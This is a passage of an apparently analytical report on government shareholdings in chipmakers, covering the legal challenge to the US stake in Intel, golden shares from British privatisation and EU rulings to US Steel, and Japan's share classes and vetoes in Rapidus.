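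The government can also point out that Intel agreed to the deal. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had unlawfully seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts that seizure with the recent deals, to which companies have consented, even if some may have done so under duress. Consent is a defense to the claim that the government took someone's property, but not to Paisner's claim, because a company cannot give an agency a power that Congress withheld.

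When Intel announced the deal, it told investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch might later find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable". It added that Commerce was the only part of the government bound by the contract, so no other part had promised not to challenge the deal.

### Whether Intel received anything of value

Paisner also claims that Intel gave away its stock. Commerce promised to pay grants it already owed or had promised, and traditional contract law does not treat a promise to perform an existing duty as payment for something new. Paisner therefore accuses the directors of *waste*, or giving away company assets for practically nothing. He quotes Trump's post of August 25, 2025: "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL".

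Commerce already owed Intel only part of the $5.7 billion in grants that it paid at closing. By June 2025 Intel had earned and requested $850 million, about 15 percent of the total. It still had to reach milestones to qualify for the rest, and in July it had announced that it was slowing construction in Ohio. The deal removed the risk of missing those milestones, along with the government's claim on future profits. However, Intel had already spent enough on eligible projects to cover the grants, so it might well have received much of the money eventually if the government had kept to the contract.

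How much new money the deal brought Intel depends on what the company would have received without it. At $24.80 each, the share price when the parties signed, the 433.3 million shares were worth $10.7 billion. If Intel would have received a fraction *p* of the $8.87 billion anyway, the deal brought it roughly (1 − *p*) × $8.87 billion in new money.

| Fraction of the grants Intel would have received anyway | New money from the deal | Value of the shares minus new money |
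|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| One half | $4.4 billion | $6.3 billion |
| All | $0 | $10.7 billion |

The calculation treats all the shares as delivered and leaves out the warrant, the value of early payment and the release from the grant conditions. Even on the assumption most favourable to Intel, that the government would otherwise have paid nothing more, the company gave up stock worth $1.9 billion more than the cash, a discount of about 17 percent. SoftBank, which agreed to invest in the same week, paid $23 a share. At that price, the government's shares would have cost about $1.1 billion more.

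Paisner can therefore make a decent case that Intel got a poor price, but waste is much harder to prove. Under Delaware law, the board's judgment of what new shares are worth to the company is final unless there was actual fraud. To find waste, a court would have to conclude that no sensible businessperson could have thought the exchange fair. Directors who believed that the administration would keep withholding the grants could reasonably prefer $5.7 billion now to years in court, and could also count the government's goodwill as a benefit.

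The defences on authority and value are in tension. If the $8.87 billion was the price of the shares, Intel received something for them, but Commerce spent a fund for building factories on buying stock. If the money was still a grant and the shares were only a condition, Commerce's actions are easier to defend under the CHIPS Act. But Intel already had a contract for the grants without that condition, which is the central point of Paisner's complaint.

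### Whether the directors took the votes for themselves

Paisner says Commerce's pledge to vote with the board gave the directors a personal benefit that no other shareholder received, and that they breached their duty of loyalty by accepting it. He argues that they could have issued non-voting stock but instead "grabbed the voting power". He also seeks damages on his own behalf, saying the pledge weakened his vote. That claim may fail because Delaware's Supreme Court decided in 2021 that claims about dilution normally belong to the company.

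The accusation of disloyalty could matter more to the directors personally than the argument over price. Delaware lets companies shield their directors from damages for carelessness, as most large companies do, but not for disloyalty.

The directors can reasonably answer that without a voting pledge, they would have been giving about a tenth of the votes to a government whose president had just tried to remove their chief executive. Keeping the government out of Intel's affairs protected every shareholder who did not want political control of the company. The pledge's benefit to the directors is also modest. At the government's present holding and Intel's usual turnout, a challenger would need about 54 percent of the other shareholders' votes instead of just over half, and the directors cannot sell that advantage.

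Intel's board could have kept the government from influencing shareholder votes without affecting a challenger's chances of winning board seats. It could have issued non-voting shares, as Paisner says, or required *mirrored voting*, in which a shareholder must divide its votes in the same proportions as everyone else's. Delaware courts are more sceptical of arrangements that help directors keep their seats, so this may be the hardest part of the case for the board if, as Paisner alleges, the minutes contain no discussion of neutral alternatives.

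### From Chancery to federal court

On April 10, 2026, Commerce moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports. It used a statute that lets federal officers and agencies move cases against them out of state courts, which is meant to prevent state judges from obstructing federal business. The move also took a dispute about directors' duties away from the judges who know that subject best. The federal court must still apply Delaware law to the claims against the directors.

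Justia's copy of the court docket, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), lists Richard Andrews as the judge and shows two motions to dismiss filed on May 21. Intel and its directors filed one, with a sealed brief, and Lutnick and Commerce filed the other. When considering such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. So the court doesn't have to decide yet whether Shapiro threatened Intel.

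The court will hold a hearing on December 10, 2026, according to Stan. The judge could end the case on a preliminary point, such as Paisner's failure to ask the board to sue, without deciding whether the government may own the shares. The defendants might also win on the claim about directors' duties and lose on the CHIPS Act claim, or the reverse. If any claim survives, Paisner could seek further documents and question witnesses under oath, probably including Shapiro.

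### What cancelling the shares would mean

Paisner asks the court to declare the agreement void, cancel the government's shares and warrant, and release the shares that Intel holds in escrow. Commerce owned about 290 million shares outright after Intel's August 2026 share sale. At the November 27 closing price of $57.40, those shares were worth about $17 billion. Cancelling them would reduce the total number of Intel shares by 5.5 percent, so someone who owned 1 percent of the company would then own about 1.06 percent.

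The complaint contains no request that Intel return the money. A court that undoes a contract usually tries to put both sides back where they started, so the government would surely ask for its $5.7 billion back, or for the original grant conditions to be restored. The United States can be sued only where Congress has permitted it, so an order against Commerce is also harder to obtain than one against a private investor.

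If the court restored the 2024 grant contract, Commerce could regain more control over Intel than it lost. It would give up a block of votes that it has promised to the board, and the warrant that penalises a sale of the foundry business. It might get back the milestones and the right to withhold or reclaim money when Intel failed to complete a factory, but only if the court also undid the separate amendment that removed those terms.

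A ruling that struck out only the voting pledge and let Commerce keep its shares could have the opposite effect from the one Paisner wants, because Commerce would then be free to cast its 5.5 percent of the votes against the directors.

### Influence since the deal

In August 2026, when Intel was about to announce a $15 billion sale of new stock, Tan called Lutnick to ask for his approval. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Lutnick approved of the plan and that the government chose not to buy any of the new shares. Tan did not legally need that approval, because the agreement gives Commerce no veto over new stock.

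Tan probably called Lutnick about the stock sale because Commerce owned Intel shares. Companies often consult their largest investors before issuing new stock, so an investor with no other power over Intel might have received the same call. But Lutnick also runs the department that licenses Intel's exports and administers its CHIPS Act funding, and part of the money from the sale was for Intel's delayed factory in Ohio. His disapproval would have worried Intel even if Commerce had owned no shares.

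The events of August 2025 are better evidence about the source of the government's influence, because it did not yet own Intel shares. Trump's post brought Tan to Washington, and the threat to withhold grants and goodwill got the government a tenth of the company. The same kind of pressure could also explain Intel's later efforts to please the White House, such as hiring a Trump economic adviser to run its government affairs.

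Nvidia offers a comparison, since the government has announced no shareholding in it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, and the board rejected his offer to return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump publicly called for his reinstatement on Sunday, November 22, and that the board voted unanimously to bring him back the next day. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards in an interview quoted in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

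Trump had an interest in claiming credit for the decision, and Nvidia's chairman said it was in the best interests of stockholders and others. The administration had also assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns, and that alone might have changed a careful board's mind. But only the government could give that assurance, and Nvidia depends on the same government for its export licences. The board reversed itself within days of refusing, and a day after Trump's public appeal, so it very likely took his wishes into account. Trump therefore appears to have had more say over who runs Nvidia than Commerce's shares give it over who runs Intel, where it must vote for the board's nominees.

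The Intel stake has changed the incentives of the officials who hold it. Lutnick now has a reason to care how Intel does, including whether it finds customers, and Trump has posted an AI-generated picture of himself admiring a chart of its share price. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* (Rosciglione, 2026), objects that a company under this kind of pressure starts making decisions to suit the government instead of its shareholders. Ownership may also restrain the government a little, because threats against Intel now cost the government money. If another presidential attack on Tan lowered the share price by $10, Commerce would lose about $2.9 billion on paper.

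## Golden shares, from British privatisation to US Steel

In June 2025, two months before it bought shares in Intel, the US government acquired one share in US Steel. The share pays no dividends and the government may not sell it. Yet it lets the president stop US Steel from closing a steelworks, while the Commerce Department's hundreds of millions of Intel shares give it no power to stop Intel from closing a fab. This *golden share* was the first in the United States, but European governments had used them for about forty years and had fought over them in court.

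### What Britain kept when it sold

The British government devised golden shares in the 1980s, when it was selling state-owned companies to private investors, as Cooley, Carone and Liu explain in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (2025). Ministers wanted to sell the companies without letting foreign bidders take control, but selling the ordinary shares meant losing their votes. So the government kept one special share and wrote the share's powers into the company's articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter.

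BAA, which owned Britain's main international airports, had a typical golden share. The company's articles barred anyone from acquiring more than 15 percent of the voting shares, and BAA needed the government's consent to wind itself up or dispose of an airport, according to a summary by the European Court of Justice. Nobody could take over BAA unless the government first agreed to lift the 15 percent limit. The golden share gave ministers no say in everyday matters such as which airlines used the airports.

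The British government kept a veto over any change in controlling ownership of BAE Systems, the country's largest defence manufacturer. The Independent's *BAA under threat if court rules against golden share* mentions similar vetoes at British Energy and National Grid. By 2003 Britain had golden shares in 24 companies besides BAA. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reports that their powers included blocking foreign takeovers and asset sales, and deciding the nationality of directors. These powers mostly protected things that already existed, such as British ownership or an airport.

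### The European court's test

European Union law forbids restrictions on the movement of capital between member states. A golden share can restrict investment even if the government never uses it, because investors are less likely to buy a large stake if a minister can later stop them from controlling the company. The European Commission sued Portugal, France and Belgium over their golden shares, and the European Court of Justice decided all three cases on June 4, 2002.

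The court ruled that a veto, or a requirement for prior approval, restricts the movement of capital if it discourages people from buying shares. A government can still justify such a restriction under strict conditions, which Mondaq (2003) sets out. The government must be protecting public security or another overriding general interest, and its powers must be proportionate to that purpose. The rules must also satisfy "legal certainty", which means investors can tell in advance when the government might intervene.

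Portugal lost because it had limited how many shares citizens of other member states could buy and had required approval for stakes above 10 percent in former state companies. France lost over its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine. Protecting the country's energy supply was a legitimate aim, but the French powers "clearly went beyond what is necessary", as quoted in DW's *EU Ruling Nixes "Golden Shares"*. The French rules also gave investors no indication of when the minister would refuse approval.

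Belgium successfully defended its golden shares in a pipeline company and a gas distributor in *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Belgium* (2002). The companies had to notify the minister of certain decisions, such as the sale of a pipeline, but did not need prior approval. The minister then had a short, fixed period in which to object. An objection had to rest on a threat to energy supply and come with written reasons, which the company could challenge in court.

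In May 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Spain's powers over five companies, including Repsol and Telefónica, and against Britain's golden share in BAA (*The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules*, 2003). Britain had argued that the share relied on ordinary company law, which private investors could also use. The court disagreed because the state had acted as a public authority when a minister approved BAA's articles under the privatisation statute. A government therefore could not avoid the test by putting its veto in a company's articles instead of in legislation.

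Britain changed BAA's rules in July 2004, according to European Sources Online, and two years later a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA. Soon after the ruling, Eric Davies saw little chance that the Commission would pursue the golden shares in two defence companies, Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. Britain still has both, as well as golden shares in two dockyards, Fortune (2025) reports. Britain has since left the EU, and in April 2025 it took a new golden share in Royal Mail as a condition of the company's sale to a Czech group.

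The same test would apply if an EU government took a golden share in a chipmaker. A right to object within a month to the sale of a named fab, for stated security reasons, would resemble the Belgian arrangement. A general right to approve every large shareholder would probably fail the test, because it would resemble the French arrangement.

### How the US government got its share in US Steel

Nippon Steel of Japan agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $55 a share, or about $14 billion. The purchase needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign acquisitions for risks to national security. The committee could not agree on how to handle the risks it saw, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025.

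President Trump ordered a new review in April. His order of June 13, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), allowed the purchase only if the companies signed a national security agreement and complied with it. They signed the same day and completed the sale on June 18.

*Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) summarises the published terms. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028. US Steel must keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh, and its chief executive and most of its directors must be American citizens. US Steel also issued the government one share of new Class G preferred stock, which has no votes on ordinary shareholder matters.

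Trump said the share "gives you total control", as Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Says US Government Will Get ‘Golden Share’ in US Steel* (2025) reports. The powers in US Steel's charter are much narrower. The national security agreement is confidential, but the charter is public, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant article as the company filed it in June 2025. It lists what US Steel may not do without written consent:

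| Act that needs consent | Consent needed until |
|---|---|
| Change the charter, except as the national security agreement provides | No end date |
| Change the company's name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the United States | No end date |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investments | No end date |
| Close, idle or sell Granite City Works in Illinois, except for temporary idling or events beyond the company's control | June 18, 2027 |
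| Close, idle or sell any other production location, with the same exceptions | June 18, 2035 |
| Fail to follow the recommendations of the Treasury and Commerce departments on trade actions | No end date |
| Make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | No end date |
| Let its average spot price over six months fall below 85 percent of a market index | No end date |
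| Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, except loans on commercial terms from state lenders and research funding in Japan | No end date |
| Cut employees' base salaries | June 18, 2030 |
| Make material changes to its sourcing of raw materials and steel in the United States, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers | No end date |

The companies' published summary also mentions a veto over moving production or jobs abroad. The charter article has no separate clause on this, so the government would have to rely mainly on the limits on closures and sourcing.

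Some of the vetoes may have little effect. US Steel sells much of its output at fixed prices or under index-linked contracts, and an analyst quoted by S&P Global (2025) says this already limits how far its prices can fall below the market. The United Steelworkers union complained that the share would not stop Nippon Steel from moving production from unionised plants in Pennsylvania to non-union ones in Arkansas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*.

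### Who gives consent, and for how long

While Trump is in office, the charter requires consent from "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee", and at any other time from the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to Spotlight PA (2025). The charter also bars some people from serving as his designee, including anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace US Steel's management.

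The holder of the share may also appoint and remove one director. Nippon Steel appoints up to eight others, so the government's director has at most a small fraction of the board's votes. *Trump administration offers details of its ‘golden share’ in US Steel deal* (Boak and Levy, 2025) reports that the president can also veto the choice of two other independent directors.

Trump filled both roles in November 2025. His *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President* (2025) cites a newer version of the charter and names William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, as his designee. Kimmitt's part of the department also investigates complaints about unfairly cheap imports, including any from US Steel. The letter appoints David Shapiro as the government's director. He is apparently the same Commerce lawyer who had presented Intel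 with its terms that August. Both men keep these roles only while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

The share never expires, but the protection for jobs and plants weakens over time. US Steel can close Granite City without consent from June 2027, and any of its plants from June 2035. A future president might also change the arrangement sooner. Trump reopened the case under a clause in Biden's order that reserved the power to issue further orders, and his own order contains the same kind of clause.

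### Granite City

Within three months, the government threatened to use its veto. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City Works, near St. Louis, that operations would stop in November, although it planned to keep paying them. The plant was processing steel slabs that the company made elsewhere. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, and said he would not allow the shutdown and Trump would use the golden share. This account comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025).

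US Steel reversed its decision on September 19. The company said its goal had been "to maintain flexibility" and that it was pleased to have found a solution (The Japan Times, 2025). Three days later the White House confirmed that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Transport Topics, 2025).

Some accounts say that Trump exercised the veto, but the White House described a threat to use it. US Steel backed down before anyone had to decide whether its plan violated the charter. The company might have argued that it was only idling the plant temporarily, since the workers would have stayed on the payroll. The exception for temporary idling could be a large one. Burnes (2025), in *What the U.S. Steel sale means for Minnesota's Iron Range*, notes that "temporary" idling can last indefinitely, and gives the example of two mining operations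 where the rival steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs had laid off 630 miners.

Still, the charter put the government in a strong position because US Steel needed written consent for a closure, so Trump could block one by not replying. Without the clause, the government would have had to find a law that the closure broke or offer the company something to stay.

In testimony to a group of members of Congress in January 2026, Burritt (2026) said that US Steel was restarting a blast furnace at Granite City, that demand for steel was solid and that tariffs had helped the industry. The golden share may have kept the plant open long enough to benefit, but it does not include the right to order a restart.

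### The legal basis, and what the share added

The government's authority over US Steel is clearer than its authority to own Intel stock. The law behind CFIUS allows the committee to "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to address the security risk of a foreign purchase. Courts may not review the president's finding that such a risk exists. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, therefore concludes that the golden share has a solid legal basis. The CHIPS Act, by contrast, does not mention shareholding.

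CFIUS can impose conditions only when a foreign investor is involved, so it could not demand a golden share in Intel or Nvidia just because the government wanted more control over American chips. The government would need a new law or the company's agreement, though Intel's experience in August 2025 suggests it might be able to pressure a company into agreeing.

The share also gave the government fewer new powers than its novelty suggests. CFIUS agreements often require a company to keep operations in the United States, accept a government-approved director or guarantee supplies. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who reviewed foreign investments, told S&P Global that the golden share was "in many ways" close to what the committee often does. The Harvard comment argues that a veto is more flexible than the fixed prohibitions in most such agreements, because the company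 can seek consent case by case. This is true, but a contract can provide the same flexibility by forbidding an act "without the government's consent".

The charter does add a stronger remedy. Anything on the list that US Steel does without consent is "null and void". A company that breaks a contract usually owes damages or a penalty, but a sale made in breach may still stand. If US Steel sold a protected plant without consent, the buyer could not safely assume that it owned the plant.

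### The opposite of the Intel holding

The government can veto named acts by US Steel but owns almost none of the company. It has a large investment in Intel with almost no veto, and must generally vote as Intel's board recommends. Nippon Steel owns all of US Steel's ordinary shares and keeps the company's profits, so the government would gain nothing directly if US Steel doubled in value. The government does profit on paper whenever Intel's share price rises.

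A golden share also keeps its power when a company issues new stock. Intel's sales of new stock have reduced Commerce's percentage stake, but US Steel could issue more ordinary shares without weakening any veto on the list.

### What a chipmaker's list would need

The list in US Steel's golden share does not cover customers, product design or compliance with export law. A government that wanted a golden share in a chipmaker to cover these matters would have to list them explicitly.

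A foundry's charter might give the government control over *customers* by forbidding the foundry to make advanced chips for any new customer without the government's consent. The government could then block a suspected front company. But it could not use that clause to get chips for a favoured start-up, because the foundry could give its spare capacity to existing customers instead. Directing supply would require a different clause, such as one forbidding the foundry to sell more than 80 percent of its leading-edge capacity to customers outside an approved group.

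To influence *product design*, a government would usually need a golden share in the company that designs the chip. Nvidia's charter, for example, might require government consent to sell any new data-centre chip that lacks location verification. Nvidia would probably add the feature to keep the sales, but it could also abandon the chip. A similar clause in a foundry's charter could stop it from making chips that lacked the feature, but some designers would then go to another foundry.

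*Export compliance* is harder to improve with a veto. Illegal exports are already forbidden, and a company hiding a shipment would not ask for consent. It would be more useful to require consent before the company dismisses its head of compliance or stops auditing its customers. The government would also need information, which it could get through a security committee like the one in the US Steel agreement with CFIUS, where three independent directors report to both the board and the government. Because that committee was created by the agreement, a government could ask for one without owning a share.

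### When a veto can compel

A veto can force a company to act when the company has only two choices and the government can block one. At Granite City, US Steel could run the plant or idle it, so blocking the idling meant the company had to run it. A foundry dividing its output among dozens of customers has far too many choices for this to work.

Lawyers can get around the problem by writing a veto over inaction. US Steel may not "fail to follow" the government's recommendations on trade actions, which include requests for duties on imported steel. This is formally a limit on the company, but in practice it lets the government give instructions. A chipmaker's charter could similarly bar the company from failing to follow Commerce's recommendations on which customers to supply.

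Such a clause is harder to enforce than a ban on selling a factory. A court can declare a sale void, but if the company does nothing, there is no transaction to cancel. Cancelling a sale of chips also does little good once they are in a data centre abroad. The government would need a court order or a penalty, as it would under a contract or a regulation. Even at US Steel, where CFIUS law backs the agreement, the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman, cited in the Harvard comment, considers the government's enforcement options relatively weak.

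The government can also trade its consent for concessions. If US Steel wanted to buy a competitor, the president could agree on condition that the company reopened a mill, although the charter gives him no right to order a reopening. At a chipmaker, the best bargaining tool would probably be a veto over new shares, because fabs cost so much that their owners repeatedly need to raise money. Lip-Bu Tan asked for Lutnick's approval of Intel's share sale even though the government had no such veto.

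A clause that let ministers use either method would probably fail the European court's requirement of legal certainty under EU law, because investors cannot predict what a government will recommend or what it will demand in return for consent. A ban on closing one named fab before a fixed date would be more likely to pass, but the company would still choose its customers and chip designs.

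## Japan's three kinds of shares in Rapidus

The Japanese government owns three kinds of shares in Rapidus, a chipmaker that Toyota, Sony, NTT and other Japanese companies backed when it started in August 2022. Rapidus plans to make 2-nanometre chips at Chitose, in Hokkaido. The government has a golden share, ordinary shares with 11.5 percent of the votes, and class shares that normally carry no votes. If Rapidus gets into serious trouble, the government can convert the class shares and take nearly 60 percent of the votes.

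Rapidus had never supplied a customer when the government decided to invest. It developed its manufacturing process with IBM, opened a pilot line in April 2025 and demonstrated working transistors that July. It aims to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors* reports that the company plans to make 6,000 wafers a month at first and about 25,000 within a year.

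### The shares and the much larger research funding

The government buys its shares through the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that otherwise works mostly on software, cybersecurity and digital skills. IPA paid ¥100 billion in February 2026 and ¥150 billion in June, or about $1.6 billion in total. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which oversees IPA, planned to request another ¥150 billion for fiscal 2027, according to *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (Jiji Press, 2026).

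IPA has clearer legal authority to own shares than the US Commerce Department had in the Intel deal. In spring 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended a law on information processing with Rapidus in mind, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government to Demand "Golden Share" in Semiconductor Firm Rapidus*. The law lets IPA buy shares in a chipmaker that METI has selected, give it buildings and equipment in exchange for shares, and guarantee its debts.

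METI had to choose the company through a public call for applications, which it planned to limit to 2-nanometre-generation logic chips. According to the minutes of METI's expert panel, *第３回 産業構造審議会 商務流通情報分科会 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2025), Mori, a member from the investment firm Japan Industrial Partners, objected that outsiders would conclude that METI had already picked Rapidus. An official replied that TSMC could apply too, though he doubted that it intended to build such a plant in Japan. METI selected Rapidus in November 2025.

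The government has promised far more money for research than it has paid for shares. The annual limits in METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), a summary of its funding decisions, total ¥2.354 trillion for fiscal 2022 to 2026. That is more than nine times the ¥250 billion that IPA has invested. METI is considering another ¥300 billion for fiscal 2027.

Some of the research money has paid for buildings and machines at Chitose, which belong to NEDO, the state agency that commissions the research. Under METI's plan, *現物出資について* (2026), NEDO will give these assets to IPA once the research ends, and IPA will exchange them for more Rapidus shares. Until then, the government has additional leverage over Rapidus because the company needs the state's equipment to start production.

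The number of shares IPA receives will depend on the equipment's value. Chipmaking machines can lose value quickly even when they still work, because newer processes make them less useful. METI therefore wants IPA and Rapidus each to hire a valuer, and another expert to check the results. A low valuation would give taxpayers fewer shares for their money, while a high one would dilute the private investors.

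### Ordinary shares: 11.5 percent of the votes

In normal times, IPA may have at most one percentage point more of the votes than the largest private shareholder, however many shares it owns. The rule comes from METI's *選定事業者の選定に係る答申について* (2025), the expert council's report on selecting Rapidus. IPA is the largest voter, with 11.5 percent of the votes, so the largest private shareholder must have about 10.5 percent.

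If all investors paid the same price per share, about ¥23 billion of the ¥100 billion IPA spent in February went to voting shares. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* cites a similar figure from the Nikkei newspaper, just over ¥20 billion. IPA's voting power did not increase after the June purchase, so presumably all or nearly all of the shares it bought then were non-voting.

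The council gave two reasons for keeping the state's normal vote small. Rapidus needs to make decisions quickly in a fast-changing industry, and political or diplomatic concerns might put off customers and investors. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, has said that most of the more than 60 companies it is talking to are foreign. An American chip designer might hesitate to depend on a foundry whose board answered to the Japanese government.

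Indo, a panel member from Tokyo Gas, had suggested that the state hold just under 50 percent of the votes, because the government has to answer to the public for the money. METI chose a much lower figure. The lower figure probably reassures customers about everyday decisions, but they may still worry about the conversion terms, because a chip designer may depend on a foundry for years.

IPA is free to vote against Rapidus's management, whereas the Commerce Department has pledged to vote its Intel shares with the board. However, IPA's rules for these investments, *情報処理の促進に関する法律第47条第１項第13号及び第15号に係る出資等業務基準* (2025), require it to respect the company's business judgment as a general principle and to get the economy minister's consent whenever it uses its shareholder rights. The minister may consent to an ordinary vote if it would serve the government's semiconductor policy.

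### When the class shares gain votes

The conversion test is in a notice that took effect on February 17, 2026. METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), a presentation to the expert panel, summarises it. At least one of these serious concerns must have arisen:

- Even after steps to improve the business, Rapidus is likely to become unable to pay its debts, or to owe more than it owns, in the short to medium term.
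- The main executives cannot do their jobs for a long period, for instance because of illness or an accident.
- False accounts, a breach of the law, a serious breach of contract or a false report to the government has come to light.

The government must also first hold talks about the problem and see no prospect of concrete improvement. IPA then proposes the conversion, and the economy minister decides whether the conditions are met. No independent body has to agree, although Rapidus might be able to challenge the decision in court.

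The clause on breaches of the law could matter for compute controls. A serious violation of export law would presumably let the government convert its shares, but only if Rapidus also failed to remedy it. The government could not convert them merely because it disliked a lawful sale.

The number of votes IPA would gain depends on how much each side has invested. Private investors have paid about ¥175 billion, including ¥7.3 billion at the company's founding. The table assumes every share costs the same.

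| Situation | State's shares (¥ billion) | Other shares (¥ billion) | State's votes after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the February 2026 purchase | 100 | 175 | 36% |
| After the June 2026 purchase | 250 | 175 | 59% |
| If the state alone invests another ¥150 billion | 400 | 175 | 70% |
| If private investment also reaches the ¥1 trillion target | 400 | 1,000 | 29% |

Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* reports officials' rounder figure of up to 40 percent for February, and Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) reports up to 60 percent for June. If Rapidus reached its private investment target, conversion would no longer give the state a majority, unless IPA had also received many shares for the factory. With ¥500 billion of these shares, for example, IPA's 29 percent would become 47 percent.

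### From a missed milestone to a state majority

Suppose Rapidus cannot make enough working chips and reaches the end of March 2028 without starting mass production. Missing this milestone would not by itself allow IPA to convert its shares. The crisis would have to develop further, perhaps like this:

1. METI and IPA see the problem coming, because they monitor Rapidus's yields (the proportion of chips that work), its cash and its customer talks. They ask Rapidus to revise its plan. The state still has 11.5 percent of the votes.
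2. Customers postpone orders. Banks hold back from the more than ¥2 trillion in loans that Rapidus hopes to raise with the help of state guarantees. METI has to check progress before it approves more support, and decides not to.
3. Rapidus cuts costs and looks for new investors, but still expects to run out of money within a year.
4. The government and Rapidus discuss a rescue and find no plan likely to work.
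5. IPA proposes conversion, and the minister agrees that the conditions are met.
6. IPA converts its class shares. Its votes rise from 11.5 to about 59 percent, and those of all other shareholders fall to about 41 percent.

The council's report calls for the state to consult private investors in good faith about the rescue. But IPA would not normally need their votes to replace Rapidus's directors, because Japanese company law requires only a simple majority. The new board could then dismiss Koike, delay work on the next generation of chips, look for a foreign partner or change which customers Rapidus served. The minister still could not give orders directly to Rapidus's engineers or sales staff.

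A merger, a sale of the whole business or a change to the charter needs two-thirds of the votes. Issuing new shares in an unlisted company like Rapidus normally does too. The council wanted the state to have two-thirds in a crisis, or as close to that as its shareholding allowed. Rapidus's finance chief has said the arrangement gives the state at least two-thirds, but at present it would be about eight percentage points short. The state could choose new managers for Rapidus but might need private investors' support to raise the capital for a rescue. The Development Bank of Japan might provide that support. Rapidus counts it as a private investor, although it is affiliated with the government.

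The government also has considerable influence over whether a crisis happens. Rapidus depends on public money, so the state could bring it close to insolvency by withholding support and then convert its shares. Taking control this way would damage the state's own investment and frighten customers. A threat to stop paying would probably persuade the directors to change course long before that. Still, the class shares let the government remove directors who refuse to cooperate, which its power over funding does not.

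### What the golden share can block

One of IPA's shares is a golden share, whose vetoes apply even when there is no crisis. METI required Rapidus to accept 13 items, set out in full in METI's conditions for the investment (*指摘事項等*). The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Decisions that IPA can veto |
|---|---|
| The company's existence and charter | Dissolving Rapidus; changing the charter's terms on its purpose, governance structure, maximum number of shares, limits on share transfers or classes of share |
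| Directors | Electing or dismissing directors, but only if a non-state shareholder, alone or with partners, has at least 5 percent of the votes |
| Shares and capital | Approving transfers of shares; issuing shares or rights to acquire them, except agreed stock options for staff and directors; consolidating shares; reducing capital or capital reserves |
| Other companies | Buying shares or interests in another company; creating a company in which Rapidus would hold shares |
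| Reorganisation | Merging, splitting or exchanging shares with another company; transferring all or an important part of the business; selling shares in other companies; leasing out the whole business or handing its management to someone else |
| Core technology | Disposing of related assets, or making, changing or transferring related contracts, if this could significantly affect the business |
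| The board's powers | Changing which of the decisions above require a board resolution |

"Core technology" means secret know-how that is central to making the chips and that Rapidus has identified in its plan. IPA could therefore stop Rapidus from licensing its 2-nanometre process to a foreign foundry. It would have more trouble stopping an ordinary contract to make a customer's chips, unless the contract gave the customer access to that know-how.

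IPA can block a listed decision by voting against it, abstaining or staying away from the vote. The minister must first agree that approving the decision would raise an economic security concern or make the government's semiconductor goals hard to achieve. These tests are broad, but they limit IPA more than US Steel's charter limits the American president, who can withhold consent without meeting any published test.

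The list does not include closing or idling a factory, which the US Steel golden share covers. Rapidus could not dissolve itself or sell an important part of its business without IPA's consent, but it could apparently stop production at Chitose while keeping the plant. The golden share also gives the state no general veto over customers, chip functions or export compliance.

The veto over new shares may be the most useful to the government, since Rapidus needs hundreds of billions of yen from new investors. IPA could, for example, refuse to let a foreign rival buy a large block, or require safeguards for Rapidus's technology before consenting.

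Besides the vetoes, METI's conditions let IPA resolve certain shareholder deadlocks. If a disagreement among shareholders prevents Rapidus from electing directors, issuing shares or changing its charter for a stock market listing, IPA may decide what to do after consulting the company and the private investors. The state can use this power without waiting for a financial crisis.

### The private investors

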